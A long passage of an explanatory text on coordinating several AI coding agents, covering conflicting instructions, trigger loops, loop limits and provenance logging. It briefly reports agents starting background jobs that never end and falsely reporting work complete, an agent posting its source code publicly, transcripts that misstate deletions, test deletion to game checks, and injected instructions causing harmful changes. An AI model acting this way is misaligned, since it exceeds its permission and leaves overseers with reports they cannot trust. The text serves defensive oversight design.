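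*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a similar way of referring decisions to a person, as part of a system for enforcing rules on agents. The time allowed for an answer depends on how long the action remains reversible. Dana can take a day to choose between two unmerged designs, but Agent C has to hold a message until she answers, because nobody can recall it once it is sent. In a simulated purchasing task, the system blocked every forbidden action as long as its checks were accurate. The test covered prohibitions and spending limits, so it doesn't show how well people settle conflicting orders.

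### When agents serve different people

Suppose Dana's colleague Omar also gives Agent A tasks, using his own account with the company's identity service. Dana asks for version 214 on the test server, and Omar asks for version 213 on the same server for a customer demonstration. Both have permission to use the server, and Agent A is allowed to install either version.

Besanson proposes allowing only the actions that everyone involved has the authority to take, much as an on-behalf-of token does for one person and one agent. But both people have the right to install either version, so this rule allows both versions and the conflict remains.

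It would also be unfair to let prohibitions win automatically. If Omar told Agent A not to install anything until Monday, a deny-overrides rule would give him a veto over Dana's work. He should have that veto only if he is responsible for the server. Before a system combines prohibitions, it has to check who was entitled to issue each one.

The person responsible for the resource, such as the test server or the customer records, should decide. For the server, that might be the head of Dana's team. Dana can decide how the agents divide her workstation's memory, but controlling the workstation gives her no special right to the server. Agent A shouldn't decide by following the latest request, because Dana and Omar could then take turns overruling each other.

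Cloud companies mostly avoid such disputes by giving each tenant separate resources. Dana's team could likewise set up a second test server, which may be less trouble than arguing over the first. If the team can have only one, the team head should also decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Leaving the current version in place is usually safe, but an urgent security fix may need a different default.

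### One instruction file for every agent

The simplest proposal for avoiding conflicts is one instruction file for all agents. The AGENTS.md format was designed for this, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to its website. The file has no required fields. OpenAI, Google, Cursor and others contributed to the format, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now maintains it.

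Dana can move the project's instructions into `AGENTS.md` and reduce `CLAUDE.md` to a single line that imports it. She should also remove any `AGENTS.override.md` and check for private notes. Agents A and B would then read the same indentation rule. She could also explain what "up to date" means in `AGENTS.md`, and would only have to correct that file when an agent misunderstands it.

Agents that share an instruction file could still receive different or conflicting instructions. By default, Codex stops adding instruction files when their combined size reaches 32 kibibytes, so it may miss part of a long set that another agent reads in full. Copilot may also find contrary instructions in its own repository files, which Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* ranks above `AGENTS.md`. A shared file can also contradict itself if several people add to it over the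 years.

If Agent B adds a bad instruction to the shared `AGENTS.md`, or copies one there from a web page, every agent on the project may follow it. The account that merges the agents' work should therefore hold any change to the file until Dana has read it.

Even a perfect shared file only advises the model. Under the format's own precedence rule, an explicit request in the user's chat overrides everything in the file. That is reasonable for indentation, but a hurried request from Dana shouldn't open the customer data file. She can have the operating system block access to the customer data and still mention in `AGENTS.md` that it is off limits, so that agents don't waste time trying to open it.

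## Stopping agents from setting each other off

Even if all three agents follow the same instructions, one can mistake another's finished work for a new request. A trigger chain is a sequence in which one agent's output starts another agent's run. Dana may want one, for example to have Agent B review each fix as soon as Agent A finishes it. But a chain causes problems when it leads back to its beginning or keeps branching.

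### How one agent's output starts another

| Trigger | How it starts an agent | Example on Dana's workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Watched folder | A program starts the agent when a file appears or changes | Agent C saves a bug report, and Agent A starts on it |
| Commit hook | Git runs a script when someone saves changes to the project's history | Agent A's commit starts a review by Agent B |
| Build service | A service runs tests, or an agent, after an upload | A failed test starts Agent A again |
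| Issue or comment | The code host announces a new issue, comment or label | Agent B's comment starts Agent A |
| Mail | A new message wakes the assistant | A notice from the code host starts Agent C |
| Schedule | A clock starts the agent, which looks for work | Agent A checks for open issues every hour |
| Direct message | One agent writes to another or runs its harness | Agent A asks Agent B for a second opinion |

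Li and colleagues compared the features of five agent products and found that all had some form of scheduled or background start, although in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI it was partial or off by default. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw's "heartbeat", which by default starts the assistant every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Schedules are easy to overlook because no event connects the two runs. Agent A finds an open issue and acts on it, whoever wrote it. A schedule does limit the speed of a loop, since an agent that starts every 30 minutes can run only 48 times a day.

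One action can also start several runs. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* describes a workflow, an automated job on the code host, that runs whenever someone opens or labels an issue. Opening an issue with two labels starts the workflow three times.

### A loop that nobody authorized

Suppose Dana connects her agents to the issue tracker on the company's code host, where people report bugs and discuss changes. Agent C can file issues, Agent A can propose fixes as pull requests, and Agent B can comment on them. This is more convenient than a one-way folder of reports that she has to read first. The code host also emails Dana about every comment.

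A customer then writes that the receipt page shows the wrong total.

| Step | What happens | What the workstation can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent C reads the customer's mail | Agent C's virtual machine connects to the mail service |
| 2 | Agent C files an issue about the receipt page | The virtual machine connects to the code host |
| 3 | Agent A finds the issue, writes a fix and opens a pull request | A process under Agent A's account changes files, runs tests and connects to the code host |
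| 4 | Agent B reviews the fix and comments that the invoice page needs it too | A process under Agent B's account reads files and connects to the code host |
| 5 | The code host mails the comment to Dana | Nothing |
| 6 | Agent C reads the comment as a new request and files another issue | The virtual machine connects to the mail service, then to the code host |

Agent A now fixes the invoice page, Agent B suggests another improvement, and the loop continues.

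Dana's permissions allow every step, including Agent A's changes to its own copy of the repository. The kernel checks the account, operation and path, which don't show what started a run or how many runs came before it. Dana authorized each agent to do its own job, but nobody decided that one customer's mail should lead to an open-ended series of changes.

Monitoring on the workstation can detect processes, file changes and connections, but the issue, comment and email that link them are on remote services. A proxy that decrypts traffic could read the texts, but it would still have to determine that the second issue came from the first.

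Dana can change the settings of all three agents, but if the customer also used an agent that answered every message from the company, she would control only half of the loop. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach.

### How many runs one start can cause

Let R be the average number of further runs that each run starts. One start then leads to R runs on average, those lead to R² more, and so on:

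expected total runs = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

The expected total is 2 runs when R is 0.5, 5 runs when R is 0.8, and 20 runs when R is 0.95, so a small increase in R adds many runs when R is already close to 1. If R is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

In Dana's loop, every run starts exactly one more, so R is 1 and the loop never ends by itself. Dana could stop it without blocking every trigger. If Agent C treated only half of the comments as new requests, each lap of three runs would have an even chance of leading to another, and the loop would last two laps, or six runs, on average.

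A hop limit caps the number of steps between the first run and the last. It guarantees that a chain ends, but the chain can still be large if it branches. With R = 2 and a limit of three hops, one start yields:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 runs

With a limit of ten hops, it yields 2,047.

Runaway agents can also cost Dana money, because their models usually run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor charges for the tokens or deducts them from an allowance. An ordinary runaway program mostly wastes processor time on a computer she already owns, and her processor quotas would contain it. Li and colleagues observe that agents lack the resource limits that operating systems put on processes, even though agents use up money.

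Suppose each run takes four minutes and costs 50 cents. Dana's loop then makes 15 runs an hour. If it starts at six on Friday evening and she finds it at eight on Monday morning, it will have made 930 runs and cost $465, though her workstation might have seemed almost idle all weekend.

Later runs can also cost more than earlier ones. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to a discussion and the next agent reads all of it, the agents read 55,000 tokens over ten rounds and about five million over 100. The cost would be lower if the harness condensed long discussions or the vendor discounted text it had recently processed.

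### Loops and cascades in practice

Shapira and colleagues tried to create such loops. Their agents ran on OpenClaw, in separate virtual machines, and could use email and the chat service Discord. In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agents told two of them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That would cost 60 cents at $10 per million tokens, so a long loop can be nearly harmless.

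The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, and one of them scheduled a job to check for the other's messages indefinitely. In another test, an agent that had to keep updating and checking a file started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the same agent was given the simpler task of watching its files until nothing changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped.

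One agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Earlier, the owner had shut down an agent to stop what looked like an infinite loop, but a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

These tests show that loops are possible, but not how often they occur when no one is trying to cause them. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Agents with working schedules might have been harder to stop.

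Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Of these loops, 65 could run up charges for model use, 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, and 26 ended only if the model produced the right output. For example, an NVIDIA virtual assistant called its model again whenever the answer was empty, adding a message each time, with no limit on retries.

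Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share is probably higher. The scanner covers only Python programs built with eight frameworks, and a later check found seven loops it had missed. It also examines one project at a time, so it can't find a loop that connects two vendors' agents through an issue tracker. The study identified code that could run up a bill but didn't measure actual bills.

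Injected instructions can do harm in a much shorter chain. Suppose a stranger's mail leads Agent C to file an issue requesting a harmful change, and Agent A makes the change. That takes two runs, costs a dollar, and looks to the host like an ordinary bug fix. Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another in their experiment. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which injected text put agents into endless loops more than 80% of the time. An attacker could use such loops to run up the cost.

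A limit that stops a weekend-long loop would allow the two-run chain, so Dana still has to restrict what Agent C passes on and review Agent A's changes.

### Limits in networks, mail and build services

Computer networks have had to stop loops since long before AI agents. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) gives every packet of data a "time to live", which the sender sets and each machine that processes the packet reduces by at least one. The network destroys the packet when this number reaches zero. The newer version of the protocol has a hop limit, which falls by one each time a machine forwards the packet (Deering and Hinden, 2017, *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*). No machine has to remember earlier packets or find out why one is going in circles, but every machine has to reduce the number.

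Hop limits proved weak in internet telephony, where a server can forward one call request to several addresses. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) calculates that with two addresses at each step and the recommended limit of 70 hops, one request could become 2⁷¹ − 1 requests. In a real test with limits of at most 20, the servers flooded each other with requests for several hours and would have needed almost ten days to finish. A few servers rebooted during the test and then started forwarding requests again.

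Part of the remedy was to have servers check whether a request had already passed through them, which would have cut the total in the main example to 14. The check distinguishes loops from "spirals", in which a request returns with changes that may send it somewhere new. An attacker with enough addresses could still cause millions of requests before any repeated, so the standard added a limit on simultaneous branches. This spreads the requests over a longer time, giving operators a chance to intervene, but doesn't cap their total.

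Automatic mail replies can also answer each other endlessly. In *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, Moore (2004) recommends that programs mark such replies with an "Auto-Submitted" header and not answer messages marked as automatic. Moore also recommends sending an away notice to the same sender only once every several days, with a default of seven. Checking for the header fails if the other program doesn't add it, but the time limit still ends the exchange.

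Moore acknowledges that forged addresses can defeat these measures. The recommendations also do not cover instant messaging, which the two agents in Shapira and colleagues' nine-day test used to communicate.

GitHub's build service limits when one workflow can set off another. When a workflow acts on its repository with the token the service provides, the events this creates normally start no new workflows, unless they are explicit requests to start one. If the workflow uses that token to open or update a pull request, the resulting runs wait until someone with write access approves them.

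This rule does little to help Dana, because her agents work outside the build service and sign in with other tokens. GitHub recommends using a personal or app token when one workflow needs to start another. Dana therefore has to make the workflows ignore events from her agents' accounts, or respond only to the events she needs.

### Limits that Dana can set

Dana can combine these methods in a dispatcher, a small program that contains no AI model, runs under its own account, and decides whether an event may start an agent. She turns off the agents' schedules and other automatic triggers, as far as their harnesses allow, and has the dispatcher start the agents instead. The agents file issues and post comments through her credential broker, which can attach information that the agents don't supply.

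| Control | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chain identifier | Every run and its output carry the number of their chain | It stops nothing by itself |
| Hop limit | The dispatcher counts the steps since the first run and refuses to exceed a maximum | Chains that branch widely |
| Chain budget | All runs in the chain draw on one allowance | A cheap run that does harm |
| Duplicate check | The dispatcher refuses a request it has already handled | The same request in different words |
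| Human approval | A person must agree before an irreversible step | Approval without careful reading |

Suppose the customer's mail starts chain 57, with a limit of five hops and a budget of $5. Agent C's first run is hop 0, Agent A's is hop 1 and Agent B's is hop 2. The three agents then run again as hops 3 to 5, and the dispatcher refuses to start Agent C a third time. The loop ends after six runs, which cost $3 at $0.50 each. If every run started two others, the five-hop limit would allow 63 runs, but the budget would stop the chain after ten.

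The dispatcher should reserve the most a run could cost before starting it, because several runs may be in progress before any charges appear. The actual cost is available only if the harness or vendor reports it. Otherwise, the dispatcher has to count runs or minutes. A spending cap at each vendor is a useful backstop, but reaching it may also stop work unrelated to the loop.

The duplicate check can compare the issue's number and a digital fingerprint of the code. It shouldn't rely on wording, because a model rarely phrases a request the same way twice. If the code returns to an earlier version during a chain, two agents are probably undoing each other's changes, as they did with the indentation. The dispatcher can then stop them well before they reach the hop limit.

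Dana already approves releases and sends outgoing mail herself, so the dispatcher doesn't have to ask her about every run.

Pressing a harness's stop button is not enough to reliably stop a chain. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a harness could report that a task had stopped while its process kept running. The dispatcher should first block new starts in the chain and then end all of the chain's processes, which control groups make possible on Linux. Dana should also look for scheduled jobs the agents created, because those could restart the loop as the rebooted telephone servers did.

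### When one vendor drops the identifier

Suppose Agent B's vendor releases an update that makes the agent post comments through the vendor's cloud service instead of Dana's broker. The comments no longer carry a chain identifier, so when the next one arrives by mail, the dispatcher treats it as a new request and starts chain 58, with a new limit of five hops and $5.

Each lap is now a separate chain that never gets past hop 2, so the weekend's 930 runs appear as 310 short, inexpensive chains. The hop limit and the budget both work as designed, but neither stops the loop. A duplicate check that looks only within one chain doesn't stop it either.

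Content delivery networks, which relay websites from servers close to their visitors, have a similar weakness. A site may use several competing networks, and a mistake in its settings can make them forward a request in a circle. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) defines a header to which each network adds its name, so that a network can recognize a request it has already handled. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan worked at three competing companies, Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare. The method works only if every network preserves the header, so one that lets customers remove it exposes all the others to loops. Anyone can also forge the header's contents.

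Dana's vendors have no such agreement, so her dispatcher should treat a missing identifier as a warning. It can put all unmarked events from the agents, including the code host's notices about them, into one shared chain with a small daily limit on runs. If the limit is ten, the loop could make at most 40 runs from Friday to Monday and cost $20. This works without the cooperation of Agent B's vendor, but Agent B needs its own account on the code host, or its comments will look like Dana's.

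The dispatcher should also keep the hop counts and budgets in its own records, where no agent can change them. The identifier in a comment then only refers to those records. An agent could still copy the wrong identifier and have its work counted against another chain, so the broker should sign each identifier together with its comment.

The shared allowance is crude. If Agent B posts 15 useful reviews in a day without identifiers, the dispatcher may ignore the last five.

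### Chains that should continue

Strict limits can also stop good work. An agent may need eight rounds of editing and testing to fix a difficult bug, and a security fix in shared code may require reviews in a dozen projects at once. An overnight job loses some of its value if someone has to restart it. GitHub's approval step for pull requests is a compromise that prevents endless runs but still lets people test changes that automated jobs propose.

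Hou and colleagues also treat repetition as a normal part of an agent's work. They object only when no effective limit covers the whole loop. For instance, a limit on retries inside Agent A wouldn't stop a loop that passes through Agents B and C.

Dana can therefore choose which outputs may start which agents. Agent A's pull request may start Agent B, and Agent B's comment may send the work back to Agent A up to eight times. Comments on the code host may never start Agent C, because it has no part in reviewing code. This breaks the loop and keeps the useful exchange between the coding agents. If the code host marks its notices as automatic, a mail rule can move them to a folder that Agent C doesn't read.

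For repairs, the dispatcher can allow extra rounds while the work is improving. Agent A should continue if the number of failing tests falls from nine to five to two, but Dana should take a look if it stays at nine for three rounds. The account that merges the agents' work should run the tests, since an agent's own report may be wrong. It should use a copy of the tests that Agent A can't edit, because otherwise the agent could lower the count by deleting the tests that fail.

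When a chain reaches its hop limit, the dispatcher should pause it, keep the agents' copies of the code, and show Dana the event that started the chain. She can then grant more hops or end the chain, but no agent should be able to extend it. A network can destroy a packet at its limit because the sender can usually send it again, but an agent's half-finished repair may represent hours of paid work.

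## Recording which agent did what

The dispatcher can show Dana what started a trigger chain because it keeps its own records. Much of what her agents do never passes through it. Suppose she finds on Monday morning that a sales report, `q3.csv`, has disappeared. If her agents still shared her account, the computer's log might contain only this:

```
2026-11-30 02:00:04 user=dana pid=48213 program=rm path=reports/q3.csv result=ok
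```

Process 48213 ran `rm`, the usual Linux command for deleting files. Dana was asleep at the time, so her name on the log line shows only whose account the process used.

### Five meanings of "who did it?"

On Friday afternoon, Dana had asked Agent A to tidy the reports folder. The agent wrote a cleanup script, scheduled it for early Monday and ended its session. There are therefore five correct answers to the question of who deleted the report.

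| Question | Answer | Why Dana needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Which process? | Number 48213, running `rm` | To stop it if it is still running |
| Which agent instance? | The session of Agent A that ended on Friday | To find what else that session changed |
| Which vendor's product? | Agent A's harness, version 5.3 | To report a fault or look for an update |
| Which request? | "Tidy the reports folder" | To judge whether anyone asked for a deletion |
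| Which person? | Dana | To ask what the request meant |

The log line answers only the first question. A more useful record would look like this:

```
time=2026-11-30T02:00:04  boot=7f3a
process=48213  process_start=02:00:03  program=rm
account=agent-a  instance=A-0412
product=agent-a-harness  version=5.3
request=R-881  chain=61
requested_by=dana  approved_by=none
action=delete  path=reports/q3.csv  result=ok
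```

The record includes the start time and boot number because the kernel reuses process numbers. The kernel can identify the process, and it can also identify the agent now that each agent has its own account. A launcher that Dana controls can number each session and record the product's version. The dispatcher can add the request and the person, but only for requests that pass through it. If Dana types a request directly into Agent A's window, she has to get the request from the harness or from the agent's traffic with its model.

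Dana can record the process, the session and the product without any vendor's cooperation. The host is less useful for telling sub-agents apart, because they share an account. The version number on the workstation also may not identify the model, because a vendor can change the model on its servers without changing that number.

A record that lists only "Claude Code" could refer to any of several sessions on one machine. People who write identity standards have run into the same ambiguity. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a November discussion about standards that don't clearly separate the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy.

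### Comparing the sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | Can the agent alter it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The request, the model's replies and its tool calls | Usually | What a program did after a tool call started it |
| Tool-call log | Each tool's name, inputs and result | Not if another account keeps it | The same later effects |
| Operating-system log | Processes, file changes and connections | Not without administrator rights | The request and its purpose |
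| Remote service's record | What reached the service, and with which credential | Not if the agent's credential can't edit it | Which process on the workstation sent it |

The transcript is often the only record of Dana's exact words and the model's stated plan. But harnesses usually save transcripts where the agent's account can write, so an agent could alter one deliberately or delete it while clearing out old files. An unaltered transcript can also be wrong, because the model may write that it archived a folder it actually deleted. Dana should have a separate account copy each entry as the harness writes it, and she should check important claims against the operating system's log.

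Logs kept by an agent's software also leave out what happens outside that software. In a test described in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script wrote a file, a second program renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, a service that records agents' model and tool calls, captured the agent's part in this sequence but not the unrelated program's. It could have followed the work further if every program had passed along a shared identifier, which ordinary scripts don't do.

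A log can also include every action and still be useless. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a record showing that an agent queried a database, but not the query or the answer. They prove that if a rule depends on a field the log omits, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Dana can't check the rule "no release without approval" using a log that has no field for approvals, even if it lists every release.

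Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Level 1 prevents deletion and reordering. At level 2, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry n, fingerprint(n − 1))

If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Level 3 adds a digital signature that an outsider can check. An intruder with full control of the workstation could recalculate every fingerprint, so Dana should regularly send the latest one to another computer. Signing an old log doesn't prove that it was accurate before the signature.

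This protection needn't slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them built, checked each tool call and added it to a signed log with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. However, Aegis recorded the immediate caller more reliably than the earlier requests that led to the call.

### Where process ancestry fails

The usual way to trace an action to its origin is to follow processes back to their parents. When Agent A runs a test, the kernel records that the harness started a shell and the shell started the test program. Dana can follow these links from the test program back to the harness.

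Parent-process links don't connect the deleted report to Agent A. Agent A's harness exited on Friday, and the operating system's scheduler started the script on Monday, so the script's parent is the scheduler. The job ran under Agent A's account, which identifies the agent but not the session or the request. The links can also break within seconds, because if a parent exits before its child, the operating system assigns the child a new parent that had nothing to do with starting it.

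An agent can also act on something another agent left behind. Suppose Agent B saves a note recommending that the project drop an old package, and Agent A reads the note an hour later and removes the package. Ancestry and accounts both correctly identify Agent A as the agent that removed the package, but neither shows that Agent B's note prompted the change.

### Following a label through files

Kernel provenance deals with these gaps by attaching a label to whatever an agent touches. On Linux, a monitor can do this with eBPF, a feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The agents need no changes, but an administrator has to install the monitor. For the deleted report, it would work as follows:

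1. Agent A's session starts on Friday, and the monitor gives its process the label A-0412.
2. The harness starts a shell, which inherits the label.
3. The shell writes `cleanup.sh`, and the monitor attaches the label to the file.
4. Someone renames the file. The label stays, because the monitor attached it to the filesystem's internal entry for the file and not to its name.
5. On Monday, the scheduler starts a new shell with no label. The shell reads the script and acquires A-0412.
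6. The shell starts `rm`, which inherits the label and deletes the report.

The record of the deletion now leads back to Friday's session, although no process survived the weekend. The two main rules are short:

when a process writes to a file: labels(file) = labels(file) ∪ labels(process)

when a process reads a file: labels(process) = labels(process) ∪ labels(file)

### Three tracing systems

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which predates this use of labels for agents, captured an agent's messages to and from its model by reading them just before encryption and just after decryption. It then matched each reply with system events by checking whether the events came from the agent or its descendant processes, whether they followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether their details matched the reply, as when both contained the same filename. A second AI model looked for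 signs of trouble in the result.

In one test, AgentSight traced an injected instruction from the web page that contained it to the agent's attempt to send a system file elsewhere. It slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. But a job that runs two days later falls outside both the process tree and the time window that AgentSight uses to link events.

Agent-Warden, from September 2026, uses labels and no AI model. Besides the rules for reading and writing, it links a finished child process back to its parent, in case the parent used the child's work. Cui and colleagues ran their file-passing test 30 times with each of two versions of the system on two kinds of processor, and the system reconstructed the expected path every time. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed on one prepared scenario, but it doesn't measure how often the system would be right during a week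 of real work.

Agent-Warden's labels also might not last the weekend, because the kernel holds them in memory. They disappear when the computer restarts and can disappear when memory runs short. Agent-Warden also doesn't follow data sent between programs through pipes, shared memory or network connections. It doesn't record prompts, so it could connect the deleted report with Agent A but not with Dana's request.

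*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented around the start of October 2026, combines the two approaches. It captures the agent's messages to its model and gives each new, independent prompt its own label. The label passes to processes, files and network connections, so an investigator can trace an action to a particular exchange with the model.

The evidence for AgentLoupe consists of two case studies. In one, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a network connection after the agent had finished. In the other, one session left an instruction in an `AGENTS.md` file that changed what a later session did. AgentLoupe traced each outcome to the exchange that caused it. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it misses a link or reports a false one.

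| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it links actions to an agent | Process tree, timing and matching details | Labels on processes and files | Labels on processes, files and connections |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process later | No | Yes, while the label remains in memory | Yes |
| Captures prompts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reported slowdown | 2.9% on average | 0.2–3.5% | 4.5–8.0% |
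| Main evidence | Three case studies | One scenario, repeated | Two case studies |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because Agent-Warden was tested with an artificial burst of file and process activity, while the other two systems ran alongside Claude Code on programming tasks. A slowdown of at most 8% is tolerable on a workstation anyway. Accuracy matters more, and nobody has measured it for AgentLoupe.

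All three are largely independent of the agents' vendors, but AgentLoupe has to attach to the encryption software each harness uses and recognize the format of the harness's messages, and an update could change either. None of the papers tests tracing between virtual machines. Agent C runs in its own virtual machine, so if it files an issue that Agent A acts on, Dana still needs the chain identifiers her broker attaches.

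### When every label is everywhere

Like labels that restrict data, these labels spread through shared files. Suppose Agents A and B work in the same folder, and each starts with only its own label.

| Step | Labels on Agent A | Labels on Agent B | Labels on the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A edits `notes.md` | A | B | A |
| Agent B reads `notes.md` | A | A, B | A |
| Agent B edits `pricing.py` | A | A, B | A, B |
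| Agent A reads `pricing.py` | A, B | A, B | A, B |

From then on, everything either agent writes carries both labels. If Agent B deletes a file a week later for reasons unrelated to Agent A, the labels still list both. After enough shared edits, every agent appears to have caused everything, and the record becomes useless even though the agents keep working.

The monitor can't avoid this by inspecting the data, because it can detect that Agent B read the notes but not whether they influenced what it wrote. Agent-Warden also links a child to its parent, which adds more doubtful connections, but Cui and colleagues accept these to miss fewer real ones. AgentLoupe passes a label on even when a process merely opens a labeled file.

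AgentLoupe limits how far a label spreads by starting a new one at each prompt. It links the new label to the old one, so an investigator can still trace the influence without merging the two sets of events. Users can also set labels to expire, which reduces clutter, but a label that expires after a day wouldn't connect events several days apart.

Dana's separate copies of the repository also help, because Agent B doesn't read Agent A's unfinished work. However, the account that merges their changes reads both copies, so a simple monitor would put both labels on every merged file. That account runs an ordinary program, and Dana can have it record which copy each change came from. She then knows exactly which agent made each code change, and can use the labels for scheduled jobs and stray files.

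### Measuring how much is traceable

Nian and colleagues propose a measure called Attribution Completeness. It counts the actions whose whole chain of responsibility an investigator can recover, from the program that acted to the person or organization that started the work:

Attribution Completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

Suppose Dana's agents take 200 relevant actions in a week, such as changing files and sending requests. If she can trace 150 of them from the process through the agent and the request to a person, the result is 150/200, or 75%.

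Partial chains count for nothing. If she can trace 30 of the other 50 actions to an agent but no further, and the last 20 only to a process, the result is still 75%. A companion measure, the average depth of the recovered chains, gives partial credit. With four links in a complete chain, it is:

(150 × 4 + 30 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 200 = 3.4 links

That is 85% of the maximum, which sounds better than it is, because Dana can't find out who requested a quarter of the actions.

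The total has to include actions that nobody logged. If her log contains only 180 of the 200, dividing by 180 gives 83%, which is too high. She can get a true total by running a test in which she knows every action in advance. She should also check which chains are incomplete, since 50 untraced scheduled jobs would worry her more than 50 untraced edits to a draft. Nian and colleagues haven't yet fully audited a deployed system, so there is no typical score to compare hers with.

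### Tracing an agent to a vendor's account

Dana can see the messages from a stranger's agent, such as one that answers every message from her company, but her logs don't show who runs it. The model's vendor has a record of the account but can't tell which of its many sessions wrote to her. Hugging Face had the same difficulty when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source.

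*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the two sides with a planted marker. An authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. It then asks vendors to search their logs for that content within a short period, and a match leads to a session and an account.

If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, the marker can be a unique reference code, which an exact search will find as long as the code reaches the model. An operator who is trying to hide could remove the code by rewriting all incoming text, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning, such as a particular combination of tone and topic. They planted five such properties and counted a session as a match if it contained at least three or four, depending on the setting.

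| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

False matches are a serious problem at a vendor's scale. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were reading web pages during the search period, a 10.6% rate would produce about 1,060 false matches alongside the one true match. Planting seven properties and requiring the search to find six lowers the false-match rate to 0.23%, or about 23 sessions, but the search then finds only 76.7% of marked pages. Investigators can use these markers to draw up a shortlist, but not to prove who ran an agent.

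Chocron and colleagues recommend accepting requests only from authorized parties, keeping a record of each request, and having the vendor review a match before acting on it. The vendor runs the search internally, so the requester doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions. The researchers used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and prepared hacking exercises, not a vendor's real logs. The method can't find an agent whose model runs on its operator's own hardware.

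The same search could start with a victim and lead to Dana. If Agent C pestered strangers, a vendor might trace the activity to her company's account. Her own records would then have to show which session was responsible and who started it.

### Work on standards

Identifying a request as it passes through other companies' services requires a shared format, which better records on one workstation can't replace. Two bodies are discussing what the format should cover.

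NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof record, and how to tie an action back to a person's authorization. They also want to track where prompts and data came from. The project would start with agents inside organizations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would cover Dana's three agents before the customer's.

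The paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session, still called the demonstration project "planned".

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is also at an early stage of work on this. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting about tracing agents that act for people across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session on the topic went ahead at its November meeting in San Francisco. According to the agenda, the session was exploratory, not a working group meeting, and presentations of proposed solutions were not allowed. The topics included privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and a draft charter defining a working group's task.

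The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft and not a standard, describes records from which an investigator could reconstruct the full path from a user's intent, through each delegation, to the final action. Vendors and services would have to produce those records, so Dana can't impose the format from her workstation, but she can choose field names that will be easy to convert later.

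### Causing an action and being responsible for it

Even a complete chain doesn't settle who is to blame. Suppose a stranger's mail leads Agent C to file a harmful request, Agent A carries it out, and Dana approves the change without reading it. The mail, both agents and Dana's approval all contributed to the harm.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate graphs of who gave authority to whom and where information came from. The stranger appears only in the information graph, because the mail influenced the agents but its sender had no right to instruct them. Dana appears in the authority graph even if she never saw the mail. A log that combines the two graphs might list the stranger as having "requested" the change, which would make the change look legitimate.

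Sometimes a combination of actions is at fault. The receipt page failed only because Agent A changed the `total` function and Agent B added a call to the old version. A fair record lists both edits, and responsibility may lie with whoever merged them without running the tests. Nian and colleagues allow for such cases by replacing the chain with a network of contributors.

In the more ordinary example of the deleted sales report, Dana asked Agent A to tidy the folder, and the agent caused the deletion. Whether she is responsible depends on what "tidy" could reasonably mean, whether she had a backup, and whether the vendor had promised that its agent would ask before deleting files. Flanagan notes that helping to settle liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The log can show what each party authorized and did, but people have to decide what duties the parties had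 to one another.

### The privacy cost of recording prompts

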